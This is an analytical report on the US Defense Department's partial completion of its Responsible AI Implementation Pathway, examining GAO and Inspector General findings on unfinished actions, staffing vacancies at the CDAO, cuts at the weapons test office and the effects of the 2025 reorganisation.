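In one possible case, the 29 unfinished actions are all those under the requirements, ecosystem and workforce tenets, which contain 4, 12 and 13 actions. The 35 that DOD has completed are then all those under governance, warfighter trust, and product and acquisition. A programme office buying software to recognise vehicles in drone footage would have standard contract clauses, a testing framework and guidance on monitoring the system in service. It might struggle to find people trained to use them, and the formal requirements for the software might be vague. But most of the Pathway's direct safeguards for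 that system would exist.

In the other case, DOD has completed none of the 23 actions under the warfighter trust, product and acquisition, and requirements tenets. Six unfinished actions elsewhere bring the total to 29, so this plan would also be 54.7% complete. The department would have most of its oversight arrangements, career fields and international contacts in place. But the same programme office would have to write its own contract terms and work out how to test the software, and operators would have no common procedure for reporting that the software had begun to miss vehicles.

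Weighting the actions could reduce the problem. Weights based on cost would favour the AI test range, which could be important or merely expensive. Weights could instead favour actions that other offices are waiting for, such as the standard curriculum. Lead offices would probably argue over any choice of weights, and a simple total avoids that dispute. Publishing the status of each action would also avoid it, and would let readers decide which actions matter.

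### Counting tasks is not the same as measuring results

Even a detailed list of completed actions would not show whether they had changed how DOD builds and uses AI. The department recognised this early. In a 2021 memorandum, Hicks asked for metrics as well as actions, the government technology outlet MeriTalk reported. Action 1.1.3 was meant to measure adoption as well as progress.

According to Bureaucracy Times, GAO found that the CDAO had been tracking the completion of individual actions but had not developed metrics for implementing Responsible AI. The CDAO therefore seems to have done only the easier half of action 1.1.3. That action should be among the 29 unfinished ones, unless the CDAO marked it complete because of the tracking alone. The missing metrics also affect the components, which were supposed to base their own metrics on the department's.

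The Responsible AI Toolkit, which the CDAO released in 2023, illustrates the difference. The CDAO describes it as a voluntary process for bringing AI projects into line with the ethical principles and good practice. Having released it, the CDAO can reasonably say it has delivered what the Pathway called for. But projects don't have to use the toolkit, so its release is little evidence of how many do, or of whether those that do end up with safer systems.

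DOD could measure adoption by the share of AI systems in service that have passed a test under realistic conditions, or the share whose operators have been trained in the system's limits. Either measure would require a reliable count of the systems, which DOD did not have. CDAO officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 AI use cases as of February 2026. According to EconoTimes, the officials were still seeking information and thought the real total was probably higher. If 200 use cases had adequate test records, for example, that would be 53% of the 378 reported but only 40% of a true total of 500.

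Such measures also have weaknesses. Programme offices could produce test reports mainly to raise the percentage, and reported failures could fall because the systems had improved or because operators had stopped reporting. Counting tasks takes less work, and the result is harder to misread. It was also a reasonable way to track the plan in its first year or two, when most of the tools did not exist and there was little adoption to measure. But nearly four years in, with more than half of the actions complete, the department should have been able to say something about their effects.

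In its survey of ten components, GAO came closer to measuring adoption because it asked about safeguards for particular AI systems. But GAO warned that the results do not represent the whole department, and an outside auditor's survey could not replace regular figures from DOD.

Hegseth's January 2026 strategy directs the department to measure something different, the effect of new AI capabilities on its missions. For a targeting aid, that might mean measuring how much faster a unit finds vehicles. Such metrics overlap somewhat with Responsible AI, since a tool that often misidentified vehicles should do badly on any sensible measure of mission performance. But a tool could do well on speed even if nobody could trace its training data or explain who was responsible for an error.

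### The Inspector General's warning in 2024

Before GAO reported, DOD's own Inspector General had found a similar gap between planning and measurement. Its *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office*, published on 14 November 2024, examined the CDAO's work on strategy and policy, in particular the department's 2023 strategy for adopting data, analytics and AI. It did not count the Pathway's actions.

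That strategy required the CDAO to write an implementation plan and called for performance indicators based on outcomes. The plan was still a draft in June 2024, seven months after the strategy was published. The draft assigned the development of metrics to a working group, which met in March and May 2024 with representatives of 44 DOD organisations. The group produced a work plan for measuring whether the strategy was having any effect. CDAO officials expected the group to report at the end of fiscal year 2024, and every year after that, to the CDAO Council, a more senior body that oversees data and AI across the department.

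The DoD Inspector General concluded that without this report the Council would not be fully informed of progress towards the strategy's goals. A directive and an instruction setting out the CDAO's responsibilities were also overdue. The directive had been due by 1 June 2022, three weeks before the Pathway came out. The Inspector General warned that the delays left other parts of the department without a clear definition of the CDAO's role. This could have affected the Pathway too, since the CDAO had to coordinate many of the plan's actions with those organisations.

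The Inspector General recommended that the CDAO complete the directive and the instruction, and that it publish an implementation plan describing how the CDAO Council and the components would work together to create performance measures. The CDAO's acting deputy chief for policy neither agreed nor disagreed with either recommendation, but said the CDAO was in the process of issuing the instruction. The Inspector General left the first recommendation open until it could verify that both documents had been published. GAO's 2026 report cites a chartering directive for the CDAO, so DOD evidently issued one.

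The acting deputy chief also supplied a newly approved implementation plan, and the Inspector General closed the recommendation about performance measures. This was a fair reading of the recommendation, which asked only for a plan to create the measures. But it meant the CDAO could satisfy the recommendation before anyone had used the measures to assess the department's progress.

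## Which kinds of action were left unfinished?

Press accounts of GAO's review do not break down the 29 unfinished actions by tenet, lead office or type. The clearest evidence about a single action comes from CDAO officials, who spoke to GAO about the components' Responsible AI leads (1.1.2). Appointing those leads was among the first actions completed. For most of the other actions, the evidence comes from published DOD documents and GAO audits of related subjects.

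Such evidence only suggests an action's status, and the CDAO's records may differ. A toolkit on a public website suggests that DOD has completed the action calling for it, but the CDAO may be keeping that action open until a later version appears. An audit that finds a gap suggests that the related action is unfinished, but the CDAO may have closed it years earlier because it interpreted the requirement more narrowly.

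### Governance

Action 1.1.2 also requires adequate authority, staffing and resources for the leads, but the officials mentioned only designating or hiring them. If the CDAO closed the action on that basis alone, its standard for completion was fairly lenient in at least this case.

Two other governance actions were probably unfinished in April 2026. Action 1.1.1 calls for a fully staffed Responsible AI office, but the CDAO had filled only three of ten positions by February, according to Oliverio's (2026) *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. Action 1.1.3 requires metrics for adoption, but Bureaucracy Times reported that the CDAO had not developed them.

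DOD has a much better claim to have finished action 1.4.2, the revision of Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems. The department reissued the directive on 25 January 2023, seven months after it adopted the Pathway. The new version requires AI use in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with the AI Ethical Principles and the Pathway, and makes this part of senior officials' review. The developers of a drone that selects its own targets, for example, would need plans for keeping its AI consistent with the principles. These changes closely match the action described in the Pathway, so it is very probably complete, though that is an inference from the directive itself.

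Guidance on how the components should work together on AI took longer. In March 2022, three months before the Pathway, GAO recommended that DOD finalise guidance and agreements defining the roles of the military services and other organisations. The CDAO issued its charter in November 2024, but by August 2025 it had not published the "capstone directive", which was to define the components' roles. When DOD reorganised the CDAO that month, it also ordered an update of the nine-month-old charter. GAO's earlier recommendations on collaboration were still open in May 2026, according to Bot Mutiny.

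This work may fall under action 1.1.7, an update to the department's AI governance framework, but the action's wording is too vague to be sure. If it does, DOD had probably not finished that action either. A reorganisation can also reopen finished work. The charter was complete in November 2024, but the department needed a new version the following year.

#### Staff in the oversight offices

Action 1.1.5 concerns AI expertise in DOD's oversight offices, at least one of which has lost much of its staff. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), independently judges whether new weapons work before they are fielded. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and end its contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staffing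 had recovered to 45 positions by September 2025, 36% of the original number.

The number of programmes on DOT&E's oversight list also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in fiscal year 2025. Some left for ordinary reasons, such as completed testing or cancellation, and DOT&E decided that others no longer needed its oversight. Even with the shorter list, the number of programmes per civilian post rose from about two to almost four. The comparison is rough because it excludes contractors and military staff, and not every post involves overseeing programmes.

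GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the office's remaining staff had taken on more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes GAO's warning that weapons could reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls". But GAO did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a problem the office missed.

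Fast acquisition routes are a further difficulty. DOT&E received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand its oversight of programmes on the "middle tier" pathway, which skips some of the usual acquisition steps to field systems faster. Military Times reported that by February 2026 only 15 of roughly 110 such programmes were on its oversight list. DOT&E staff warned that the services could use such routes to avoid legally required testing. A service wanting to field an AI-enabled weapon quickly might well choose one of them.

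None of these figures measures AI expertise, and the gap DOT&E's staff described to GAO was in electronic warfare. But one of the two directorates the office abolished had handled strategy, policy and emerging technologies, while the office's new units cover cyber and space. Any AI specialists in the old directorate may have moved to the new units or left. In its annual report for fiscal year 2025, DOT&E called on the department to invest in recruiting, training and retaining people in several fields, including AI.

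The evidence of a gap under action 1.1.5 is therefore indirect and concerns one of several offices. The CDAO could also have marked the action complete before the May 2025 cuts.

#### The AI inventory

DOD has had some form of AI inventory since before the Pathway, but there is good evidence that it remains incomplete. In 2022, GAO found that the department's baseline inventory left out classified activities and that DOD had no overall plan for completing it. DOD later produced a roadmap with milestones and estimated completion dates, after a request from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees the management of federal agencies. GAO then closed its recommendation, which confirmed that DOD had a plan for the inventory but not that the inventory was complete.

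In late 2024 the department was still in the early stages of listing its AI use cases. CDAO's *Statement on DoD's Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* (2024) describes building an "initial list" and holding discussions across the department about managing the risks of the listed systems. The law exempts DOD from the inventory reporting required of most federal agencies, so outsiders cannot check its list as they can check those of civilian agencies.

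GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) drew its sample of DOD purchases from a classified list of over 200 AI-related activities. That count may not be comparable with the 378 use cases DOD had reported by February 2026, because one activity could include several use cases. Neither total shows how many entries include the funding and partner details that action 1.2.4 requires.

On this evidence, DOD had made real progress on the inventory but probably had not finished it. The task is also getting harder because, according to GAO, federal agencies reportedly more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024. If DOD's use cases doubled in a year, a complete list would cover only half of them a year later unless the components kept adding to it.

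### Workforce

Action 6.1.1 was meant to correct the best-documented gap in the plan. GAO reported in December 2023 that DOD could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which positions needed people with AI skills.

To identify a workforce, DOD normally defines its work roles, each a set of tasks with the knowledge and skills they require, and then adds codes for those roles to records in its personnel systems. It also sets up a qualification programme and updates its workforce guidance. By December 2023, DOD had defined AI work roles and identified some occupations that involve AI work, such as computer scientist. It had not decided which organisations would carry out the remaining steps or when.

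GAO recommended that DOD assign responsibility for those steps, set a timeline for them, and make its main personnel plan consistent with its other strategies on AI staff. In August 2024 the department replied with a corrective action plan. It expected to code the AI work roles by September 2026, though it said it would need more money to carry out the recommendation in full. The CDAO's count was in April 2026, five months before that date, so action 6.1.1 was probably among the 29 unfinished unless the coding was well ahead of schedule.

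In its August 2024 plan, DOD estimated that it would finish its response on assigning responsibility at the end of March 2027, six months after the coding was due. This order is slightly odd, because responsibility for work is normally settled before the work is finished. It may be because the response also involved new guidance and the appointment of managers for data and AI staff in each component, which could continue after the coding. But the order suggests that, for much of the period, the people doing the coding would lack settled guidance on who was in charge of it.

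By September 2025 the department had given GAO no further information on any of the three recommendations. The one on the personnel plan was partly addressed. DOD's plan for fiscal years 2024 and 2025 included pilot projects for hiring AI and other digital specialists, with measures such as time to hire. But the plan still used different terms for these staff, including "innovation workforce" and "digital talent", both of which cover more than AI. Two offices that use different categories will produce different totals for the same staff. Bot Mutiny reported that GAO's workforce recommendations were still open in May 2026.

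Some components were working on the problem themselves. U.S. Space Force's *USSF Data and AI FY2025 Strategic Action Plan* (2025) called for a memorandum and guidebook on roles and responsibilities in managing data and AI, due between April and June 2025. The Space Force intended to base them on DOD's Cyber Workforce Framework, the department's existing catalogue of digital work roles. Using this common framework would make it easier to fit the results into a department-wide system later. However, the plan does not show whether the guidebook was finished on time, and the Space Force is the smallest military service.

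The missing codes could delay the analysis of missing skills (6.1.2) and the recruitment plans that depend on it (6.1.5). Suppose the Navy needed 300 people who could test AI models but could find only 120 in its records. It would not know whether it had to recruit all of the other 180 or already employed some of them under other job titles. The CDAO could still produce an analysis from surveys and interviews, so the state of 6.1.1 does not prove that the later actions were incomplete.

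There is less evidence of training. The CDAO's overview page, *Responsible AI*, mentions training among the things the CDAO creates for components, but does not identify the standard curriculum in 6.2.1. That curriculum is meant to cover every level of seniority, which any existing courses on Responsible AI may not do.

### Testing tools and the Responsible AI Toolkit

DOD has more finished products for AI testing than for most other parts of the plan. The CDAO runs the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, a programme that develops software for testing and evaluating AI. In its account of compliance with OMB's rules, the CDAO reported that the programme had released open-source test software and a set of frameworks for testing AI-enabled systems by late 2024, but it did not give release dates for either.

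These products correspond well to the testing framework in 2.1.1 and the toolkit in 2.1.2. The CDAO had probably completed most of 2.1.1, if the frameworks cover a system's whole life and how testers should document their results. It is less certain that the CDAO had completed 2.1.2. The open-source software could supply the toolkit's detection tools and perhaps its library of metrics. The frameworks may include the toolkit's practical guidance and test-plan templates, but a programme manager with only the software would still need to work out what to test and how much testing was enough.

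Less is clear about action 2.1.3, the AI test range linked to the components' own sites. The products the CDAO described are software and frameworks, although the word "infrastructure" in the programme's name might suggest a range. A range could well take longer than software that testers can download and run on existing computers, because it needs equipment, secure connections and agreements with the organisations that own the test sites.

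The Responsible AI Toolkit, the main product for people who build and manage AI systems, has a firmer release date. ExecutiveGov's *CDAO Introduces Toolkit for AI Ethical Compliance* (2023) reported its release in November 2023, 17 months after DOD adopted the Pathway. The toolkit is an online platform that draws on the Defense Innovation Unit's guidelines and worksheets and guides projects through assessments in modules. A project to build a recognition model for drone footage could therefore use only the modules that apply to it.

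The Pathway called for the Product Toolkit in 3.2.1 to include the same guidelines, so that action is one of the most likely to be complete. The CDAO also kept working on the toolkit after its release, and said in 2024 that it was updating the toolkit regularly. In July 2026 it was still asking components, in self-assessment questions also titled *Responsible AI*, whether they were using the toolkit effectively.

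Access may be a problem on classified work. Bot Mutiny reports that, in one response to GAO's survey, the Marine Corps said Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. DOD generally keeps classified networks separate from the public internet, so someone has to transfer the tools, check them for security and keep the copy up to date. This was one response about one use case, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. But the CDAO could correctly record a toolkit as finished while some of its intended users could not reach it.

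There is little evidence about the guidance on when to use these products (3.2.2) or the monitoring of systems in service (2.2.3). The toolkit is still on the CDAO's website, which is good evidence for 3.2.1 but not much evidence about either later step.

The CDAO also did work that corresponds less closely to the Pathway's actions. Its 2024 statement describes guidelines for using generative AI, and a further toolkit on that subject was in preparation. The Pathway dates from June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Generative AI became urgent after the plan was written, so work on it may have improved DOD's safeguards without raising the number of completed actions.

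### Purchasing and requirements

It is much less clear whether DOD finished the standard contract language in 3.1.1. The CDAO's 2024 statement does not mention an Acquisition Toolkit or model clauses among its Responsible AI products, but it lists those products only as examples. Potomac Officers Club's *GAO Highlights Need for Pentagon-Wide AI Acquisition Guidance in New Report* said an earlier GAO review found that some components had informal resources for buying AI, but not component-wide policy. GAO urged DOD to write guidance for the entire department.

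In April 2026, GAO published another review, which covered 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including four purchases at DOD. It examined 44 contracts and agreements that the agencies awarded between September 2018 and February 2025. OMB wanted agencies to use an online repository to share what they learned from buying AI. Officials at all four agencies told GAO that they were not prepared to do this because their policies did not require anyone to collect the lessons. GAO recommended that each agency change its policy, and DOD agreed.

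GAO cited contract terms on data rights and testing as examples of the practices that agencies were failing to pass on. The Pathway's Acquisition Toolkit was supposed to cover both. Suppose a programme office bought recognition software under a clause that let the government test the vendor's model, then discovered that the clause covered the version first delivered but not later updates. If nobody recorded this, another office could easily sign the same defective clause.

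The finding that DOD lacked a policy on collecting lessons bears most directly on action 1.2.2, the repository of examples of AI use and lessons from them. Without such a policy, the repository would have had no dependable supply of lessons from purchases, although components could have contributed some voluntarily. The finding doesn't prove that action 3.1.1 was incomplete, because the CDAO could have written good clauses and stored them on an internal website without the policy.

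Standard clauses would also have to fit several different ways of buying AI. GAO found that some agencies in its review bought AI as a product and others as a service in which the vendor provides outputs continuously. A single test before delivery makes sense for a product but could miss later changes to a service, which may change every month. Some agencies used agreements outside the federal acquisition regulations to obtain more advanced systems, and contract wording based on those regulations might not work in such agreements. A version of the toolkit that covered only conventional contracts might count as complete but give limited help to the offices buying the newest technology.

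In other cases, companies offered AI to agencies that had no specific requirement for it. Buying AI this way is a particular problem for the requirements tenet, which assumes that the military decides what a system must do before looking for one. If a company offers the Navy a finished targeting aid, the Navy may be tempted to write its requirements to match the product. A repository of tested requirements (4.2.1) would help most in that situation, because officials could compare the company's claims with a standard that someone else had written.

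It is unclear from public information whether that repository exists. In GAO's survey, four of the ten respondents said that no requirements for their selected use case matched the Responsible AI tenets, according to EconoTimes. A working repository should have made this less common, but some programmes may have set their requirements before it was available, or their officials may not have known about it.

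The status of Action 4.1.1, the Joint Staff's memorandum on how the joint requirements process should change, is equally uncertain. Bot Mutiny reports that Joint Staff officials told GAO they had trouble coordinating work from the Pathway while the Responsible AI Working Council was not meeting, between late 2024 and August 2025. This is the only action that the Pathway assigns the Joint Staff to lead, so the memorandum may have been part of the work they had trouble with. The officials could also have meant work that every component shares, such as reporting AI activities for the inventory. Even a finished memorandum might not be public, since it is advice from one part of the department to another.

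### Work with allies and other agencies

Work with other federal agencies evidently continued after the administration changed in January 2025. In late 2024, the CDAO was co-chairing a White House working group on AI risk management, which was adapting DOD's Responsible AI Toolkit for use across the government. The department's own coordinating body, the Working Council, did not meet for a long period. EconoTimes reported that GAO linked this pause partly to a government-wide risk-management effort, which seems to have taken up time in the same months.

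The administration put speed first but still had a use for at least one of the Pathway's products, the toolkit. *Dr. Matthew Kuan Johnson*, the National Cryptologic Foundation's undated biography of DOD's chief of Responsible AI, describes the toolkit as a focal point of one part of *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025. The biography presumably dates from September 2025 or later, because it uses the name Department of War. According to the biography, Johnson also chairs a White House working group on AI assurance that develops resources to help agencies meet federal requirements on AI risk.

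This is evidence that the CDAO was carrying out some of the interagency actions under heading 5.1, but it does not show that they were complete. The coordination with the intelligence agencies in 5.1.2 has no natural end, and a White House group on risk management may have little to do with it. The legislative strategy in 5.1.4 would be mostly internal and could exist unnoticed.

The evidence on allies is older. In its 2024 statement, the CDAO said it had convened the Partnership for Defense, an event where the United States and its partners discuss the responsible use of AI. The office's organization chart of 13 February 2025 included units for Responsible AI and for international and strategic engagement (CDAO, 2025). In September 2025, the CDAO's overview page still described the office as taking part in international Responsible AI work.

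DOD had plainly worked with allies before 2025, but it is uncertain how much of that work continued afterwards. An organisation chart shows only that a unit existed, and a web page may stay unchanged long after the work it describes has ended. If DOD had already held the single international workshop in 5.3.3, that action would stay complete whatever happened later. The uncertainty matters more for 5.3.1, because data formats and software change, so agreement on them would need regular attention.

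The open-source test software has some value under heading 5.2, which covers industry, universities and civil society. A company can run the same tests as the government before it offers a product, and a university can look for weaknesses in the tests. But releasing software is not one of DOD's tasks under that heading, which include a ranked list of research gaps for the White House (5.2.1) and a communications strategy (5.2.4).

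### The evidence by tenet

Officials reported the completion of only one action in the table below, 1.1.2. The other entries are inferences from published documents, DOD statements or audit findings, not the CDAO's own classifications.

| Tenet | Evidence of completion | Evidence of a gap | No clear public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Component leads named (1.1.2); weapons directive revised (1.4.2) | Vacancies in the Responsible AI office (1.1.1); no adoption metrics (1.1.3); cuts at the test office (1.1.5); incomplete inventory (1.2.4) | Yearly component reports (1.2.1); possible new review of warfighting systems (1.4.1) |
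| Warfighter trust | Testing frameworks (2.1.1); test software, covering part of the toolkit (2.1.2) | Tools unavailable for at least one classified use case | Test range (2.1.3); guidance on monitoring (2.2.3) |
| Product and acquisition | Responsible AI Toolkit (3.2.1) | No policy requiring staff to collect lessons from AI purchases | Standard contract language (3.1.1); guidance on when to use the product tools (3.2.2) |
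| Requirements | None | Four of ten surveyed use cases had no requirements matching the tenets | Joint Staff memorandum (4.1.1); requirements repository (4.2.1) |
| Ecosystem | Interagency work into 2025 (5.1); meetings with allies by 2024 (5.3) | None | Extent of allied work after January 2025 (5.3); list of research gaps (5.2.1) |
| Workforce | AI work roles defined, a first step in 6.1.1 | AI staff and positions not fully identified (6.1.1) | Standard curriculum (6.2.1); career fields (6.1.3) |

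Whether an action was finished seems to depend more on the type of work than on the tenet it falls under. DOD did best with products that a central office could write and release, such as the toolkit, the testing frameworks and the revised directive. It did worse where it had to keep qualified people in their jobs or gather reliable records from many organisations. The tenet is a poor guide because governance includes some of the strongest evidence of completion as well as most of the identifiable gaps.

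Two actions only partly fit this description. Naming leads involved all the components, yet it was among the first actions that DOD completed. It probably took little work, because a component could do it with a single appointment. The CDAO was responsible for the adoption metrics, and a small team could have listed them. But useful metrics would need regular data from the components, which might explain why the CDAO found it easier to count completed tasks. How much work an action takes, and whether that work has to continue, may therefore be a better guide to whether it was finished than the number of offices involved.

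GAO's earlier recommendations show a similar pattern, although they are only a partly independent check because some overlap with the Pathway's actions. GAO judged that DOD had satisfied six of the seven recommendations it made in March 2022. Most of the six were for strategies, procedures, roadmaps or common terminology, which the CDAO could supply as documents. One was for a roadmap for a shared AI development platform, and GAO eventually closed it even though DOD had stopped supporting the platform and adopted alternatives. The seventh, on agreeing the roles of the services and other organisations, was still open, as were all three of the 2023 recommendations on the AI workforce.

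The available evidence could exaggerate this pattern. DOD has more reason to publicise a toolkit than an internal memorandum, so finished actions that produced only internal documents are hard to see. Auditors also tend to examine areas where they suspect a problem. The workforce tenet might look better if DOD had published its training materials.

The sample is also small. The table identifies only five numbered actions with a probable gap (1.1.1, 1.1.3, 1.1.5, 1.2.4 and 6.1.1). Even if the CDAO classed all five as incomplete, the other 24 would remain unidentified. Still, the evidence suggests that the unfinished work included some governance actions, not only requirements, outside engagement and training. Several of DOD's clearest achievements are in testing and product tools, so it is unlikely to have neglected those areas while it built committees.

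## Why were the actions left unfinished?

Neither Bot Mutiny nor EconoTimes reports an official explanation for the 29 unfinished actions as a group. CDAO officials told GAO why the Responsible AI Working Council had stopped meeting and why the Responsible AI Division was unlikely to fill its vacancies. GAO says the CDAO faces "collaboration and workforce challenges" in supporting Responsible AI. Both problems probably slowed the plan, but no official has publicly attributed the delay of a particular CDAO action to a vacancy or a missed meeting.

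Officials explained several narrower problems, two of them before GAO began its audit in September 2024.

| Problem | Explanation | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| The Working Council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 | Other priorities, including a generative AI toolkit and a government-wide effort on AI risk management | CDAO officials, to GAO |
| The Responsible AI Division was unlikely to fill its vacancies | The CDAO was restructuring after its move under Research and Engineering | CDAO officials, to GAO |
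| The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating work from the Pathway | The problem arose while the council was not meeting | Joint Staff officials, to GAO |
| The Air Force had difficulty getting practices from other components | The problem arose while the council was not meeting | Air Force officials, to GAO |
| The CDAO's charter, due in June 2022, was still a draft in June 2024 | It needed a lot of coordination across DOD, and too few people were available to publish policy | CDAO and administration officials, to the Inspector General |
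| DOD could not fully identify its AI workforce (6.1.1) | The full work would need more money | DOD, in an August 2024 reply to GAO |

Only the explanation about money can be linked to a specific action. The Joint Staff's complaint is the next most specific, because it was about the Pathway's own work, but the published accounts do not name the actions involved.

### Vacancies in the Responsible AI Division

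A 2023 memorandum on resources authorised ten Responsible AI positions at the CDAO, including one for an AI ethicist. By February 2026 the CDAO had filled three, and officials told GAO that it was "unlikely to fill vacant positions or increase staffing" during the restructuring, Bot Mutiny reported.

The restructuring followed the August 2025 realignment, so it can explain why the division did not hire in the six months before February 2026, but not why posts authorised in 2023 were already empty by then. The CDAO may have filled most of those posts and later lost people, or it may never have filled them. If the division had ten staff until early 2025, it would have been reasonably well equipped for much of the plan's first three years, but if it never had more than three, it would have struggled from the start.

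Cuts across the department could account for some of the vacancies. DefenseScoop (2026) reported GAO figures showing that DOD's civilian workforce fell about 10.7%, from 778,188 in December 2024 to 695,248 in January 2026. A hiring freeze during that period stopped managers from filling vacant civilian posts unless an exception applied, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*. The freeze may well have prevented the CDAO from recruiting for part of 2025, although its officials are not reported to have given it as a reason.

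But the cuts are too small to be the whole explanation, unless they were unusually deep in this division. A team of ten shrinking at the department's average rate would have lost one person, but this one had seven vacancies.

The wider CDAO was losing people and units too. DefenseScoop reported that the office had eliminated its technology directorate, which received more than $340 million in fiscal year 2024. Its first chief technology officer, Bill Streilein, whom DOD hired soon after setting up the CDAO in 2022, returned to MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. A CDAO official said that closing the directorate had "minimal mission impact" because the other directorates had strong technical staff.

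Craig Martell, who had headed the CDAO, had also left by September 2024, when its acting policy deputy wrote to the DoD Inspector General and described Martell as the CDAO "at the time". These changes are weak evidence of why the Pathway's actions were unfinished, because neither man worked in the Responsible AI Division. But turnover can slow a plan that depends on agreements between offices, since a new official may need months to learn what a predecessor had promised.

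The vacancies matter most for the actions that the CDAO leads. It leads or shares the lead on 33 of the 64, which would be about three per person in a division of ten and 11 per person in a division of three. These figures overstate the load because other parts of the CDAO did some of the work, including the software for testing AI. Even so, three people could hardly write a curriculum for the whole AI workforce and maintain several toolkits while pressing dozens of components for reports.

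A vacancy at the CDAO does not directly explain a delay in an action that another office leads. For example, it would hardly have stopped the Pentagon's public affairs office from writing its communications strategy (5.2.4). A vacancy can delay such an action indirectly when the other office needs something from the CDAO first, as the components do when they add the standard curriculum to their own training. The total of 29 does not show how many of the unfinished actions were led by other offices. Those offices lead 31 actions without the CDAO, so in principle they could account for nearly all of the unfinished actions or almost none.

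Staffing can't explain the status of action 1.1.1, because that action is to fully staff the Responsible AI office. DOD adopted the Pathway in June 2022 but did not authorise the ten positions until the following year, so the CDAO began work on the plan before it had permission to hire the full team.

Other offices with work under the plan also lost staff. DOT&E, one of the oversight offices that need AI expertise under action 1.1.5, issued six rounds of layoff notices between June and October 2025 after Hegseth ordered the May cuts there, according to Defense News. A stopgap funding law paused layoffs across the government in November. An office going through such cuts is unlikely to be recruiting AI specialists. GAO reported that in June 2026 DOT&E was still analysing whether its workforce matched its workload. However, the cuts came almost three years after DOD adopted the Pathway, so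 they cannot explain any earlier failure to acquire AI expertise.

### What the August 2025 move changed

On 14 August 2025, Deputy Secretary Stephen Feinberg moved the CDAO under Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. Michael's office gained "authority, direction, and control" over the CDAO, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg orders major shakeup in Pentagon’s AI enterprise*. The DOD uses that phrase to mean the power to direct a subordinate organisation's work, including how it uses its people and money.

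The CDAO now reports to an under secretary, who has the same rank as the other under secretaries and cannot give them orders. It used to report to the Deputy Secretary, the department's second-highest official, who can settle disputes between under secretaries and order a military department to act. That earlier arrangement dated from 2021 and was meant to produce an "empowered" CDAO, according to the Congressional Research Service.

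Suppose the acquisition office was late with its guidance on writing Responsible AI into contracts (4.2.3). Before the move, the CDAO could have taken the problem straight to the Deputy Secretary. Afterwards, it would normally have to persuade Michael to raise it with his counterpart or with Feinberg, and he might prefer to save his influence for something else. Even before the move, though, the CDAO didn't control the military services' budgets, and a busy Deputy Secretary could have declined to help.

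According to GAO, the CDAO also kept its formal responsibility for overseeing AI policy. The move may have made some of the work easier. Michael's office leads three of the 64 actions and is responsible for part of the Product Toolkit, so it no longer has to coordinate those tasks with an organisation outside its control. He also brought the Defense Innovation Unit, whose guidelines form part of that toolkit, into the same group of offices.

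A reorganisation takes up staff time. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Feinberg gave Michael 60 days to deliver a department-wide AI strategy, three months to recommend changes to the CDAO's charter and 120 days to propose a future for two large data systems that the CDAO ran. These reviews probably occupied many of the CDAO's senior staff that autumn. Officials who expect their office's powers to change also have a reason to delay guidance that depends on those powers. The January 2026 strategy added to this uncertainty by directing the CDAO to align existing AI policy guidance with it, EconoTimes reported.

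CDAO (2025) announced that the move would accelerate AI transformation across the department. Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting principal deputy, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that it had. He said his office no longer had to maintain its own business office and that AI had become more prominent in the department. He acknowledged that there had been concern about "moving AI down".

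Mapes may well be right about the speed, but his examples were new capabilities and data platforms. The January strategy gave the CDAO seven "pace-setting projects", including GenAI.mil, which provides generative AI tools to DOD staff, and a project to put AI agents into command-and-control systems. An office that delivers such products faster could easily have less time to develop a standard curriculum or a repository of requirements. In that case, the office's priorities would have changed more than its authority, and this could have happened without the move.

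The dates rule out the realignment as a main cause of the delay up to that point. It came almost 38 months after DOD adopted the Pathway and less than seven weeks before 30 September 2025, when DOD had aimed to have 49 actions complete. DOD had completed only 35 by the following April, so at the time of the realignment it still needed to finish at least 14 more in under seven weeks to meet the target. The realignment better explains why the division did not recover afterwards.

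### The Working Council's pause

In her 2021 memorandum, Hicks described the Working Council as an "initial" body for input and coordination across the department. Its members were to be named within 14 days, according to Department of Defense records. The Pathway made the council permanent and gave it more to do. According to the Department of Defense, components' Responsible AI leads were to report to it on their progress and on any barriers they needed others to remove. They could take problems to the Deputy Secretary through the CDAO's governing council.

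Most Responsible AI leads needed this route because they could not overcome such barriers alone. For example, a lead whose service refused to pay for testers could report the refusal to the council and learn whether other services had the same problem. While the council was not meeting, the lead could still have written to the CDAO, but had no regular meeting at which somebody had to respond. The council was also supposed to help the CDAO report on progress across the department, so some finished work may have gone unrecorded during the pause.

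Officials from four components told GAO that they had problems in this period that "would have benefited from collaboration", Bot Mutiny reported. The Air Force was building its own governance structure for AI and had difficulty finding out what other components did. Without collaboration, a service may spend months writing rules for an oversight board that another service has already tried and revised, which would delay the work but not usually prevent it.

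CDAO officials did have the competing work they cited, and much of it concerned Responsible AI. The CDAO therefore seems to have kept working on the subject but neglected the body that coordinated its plan.

This explanation for such a long pause is only partly convincing. A two-hour meeting every month would have taken about 20 hours over ten months, plus the time to prepare and follow up. The CDAO could also have asked one of the components to run the meetings. Either the council was a low priority, or the office had so few people that even modest preparation was difficult. The second is quite plausible if the division was already as short of staff as it was in February 2026, in which case the vacancies may have been a cause of the pause.

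The pause began in late 2024, before Donald Trump took office in January 2025, so neither the new administration nor its workforce cuts could have started it, though they may have prolonged it. The council resumed in August 2025, the month of the realignment, but officials are not reported to have connected the two.

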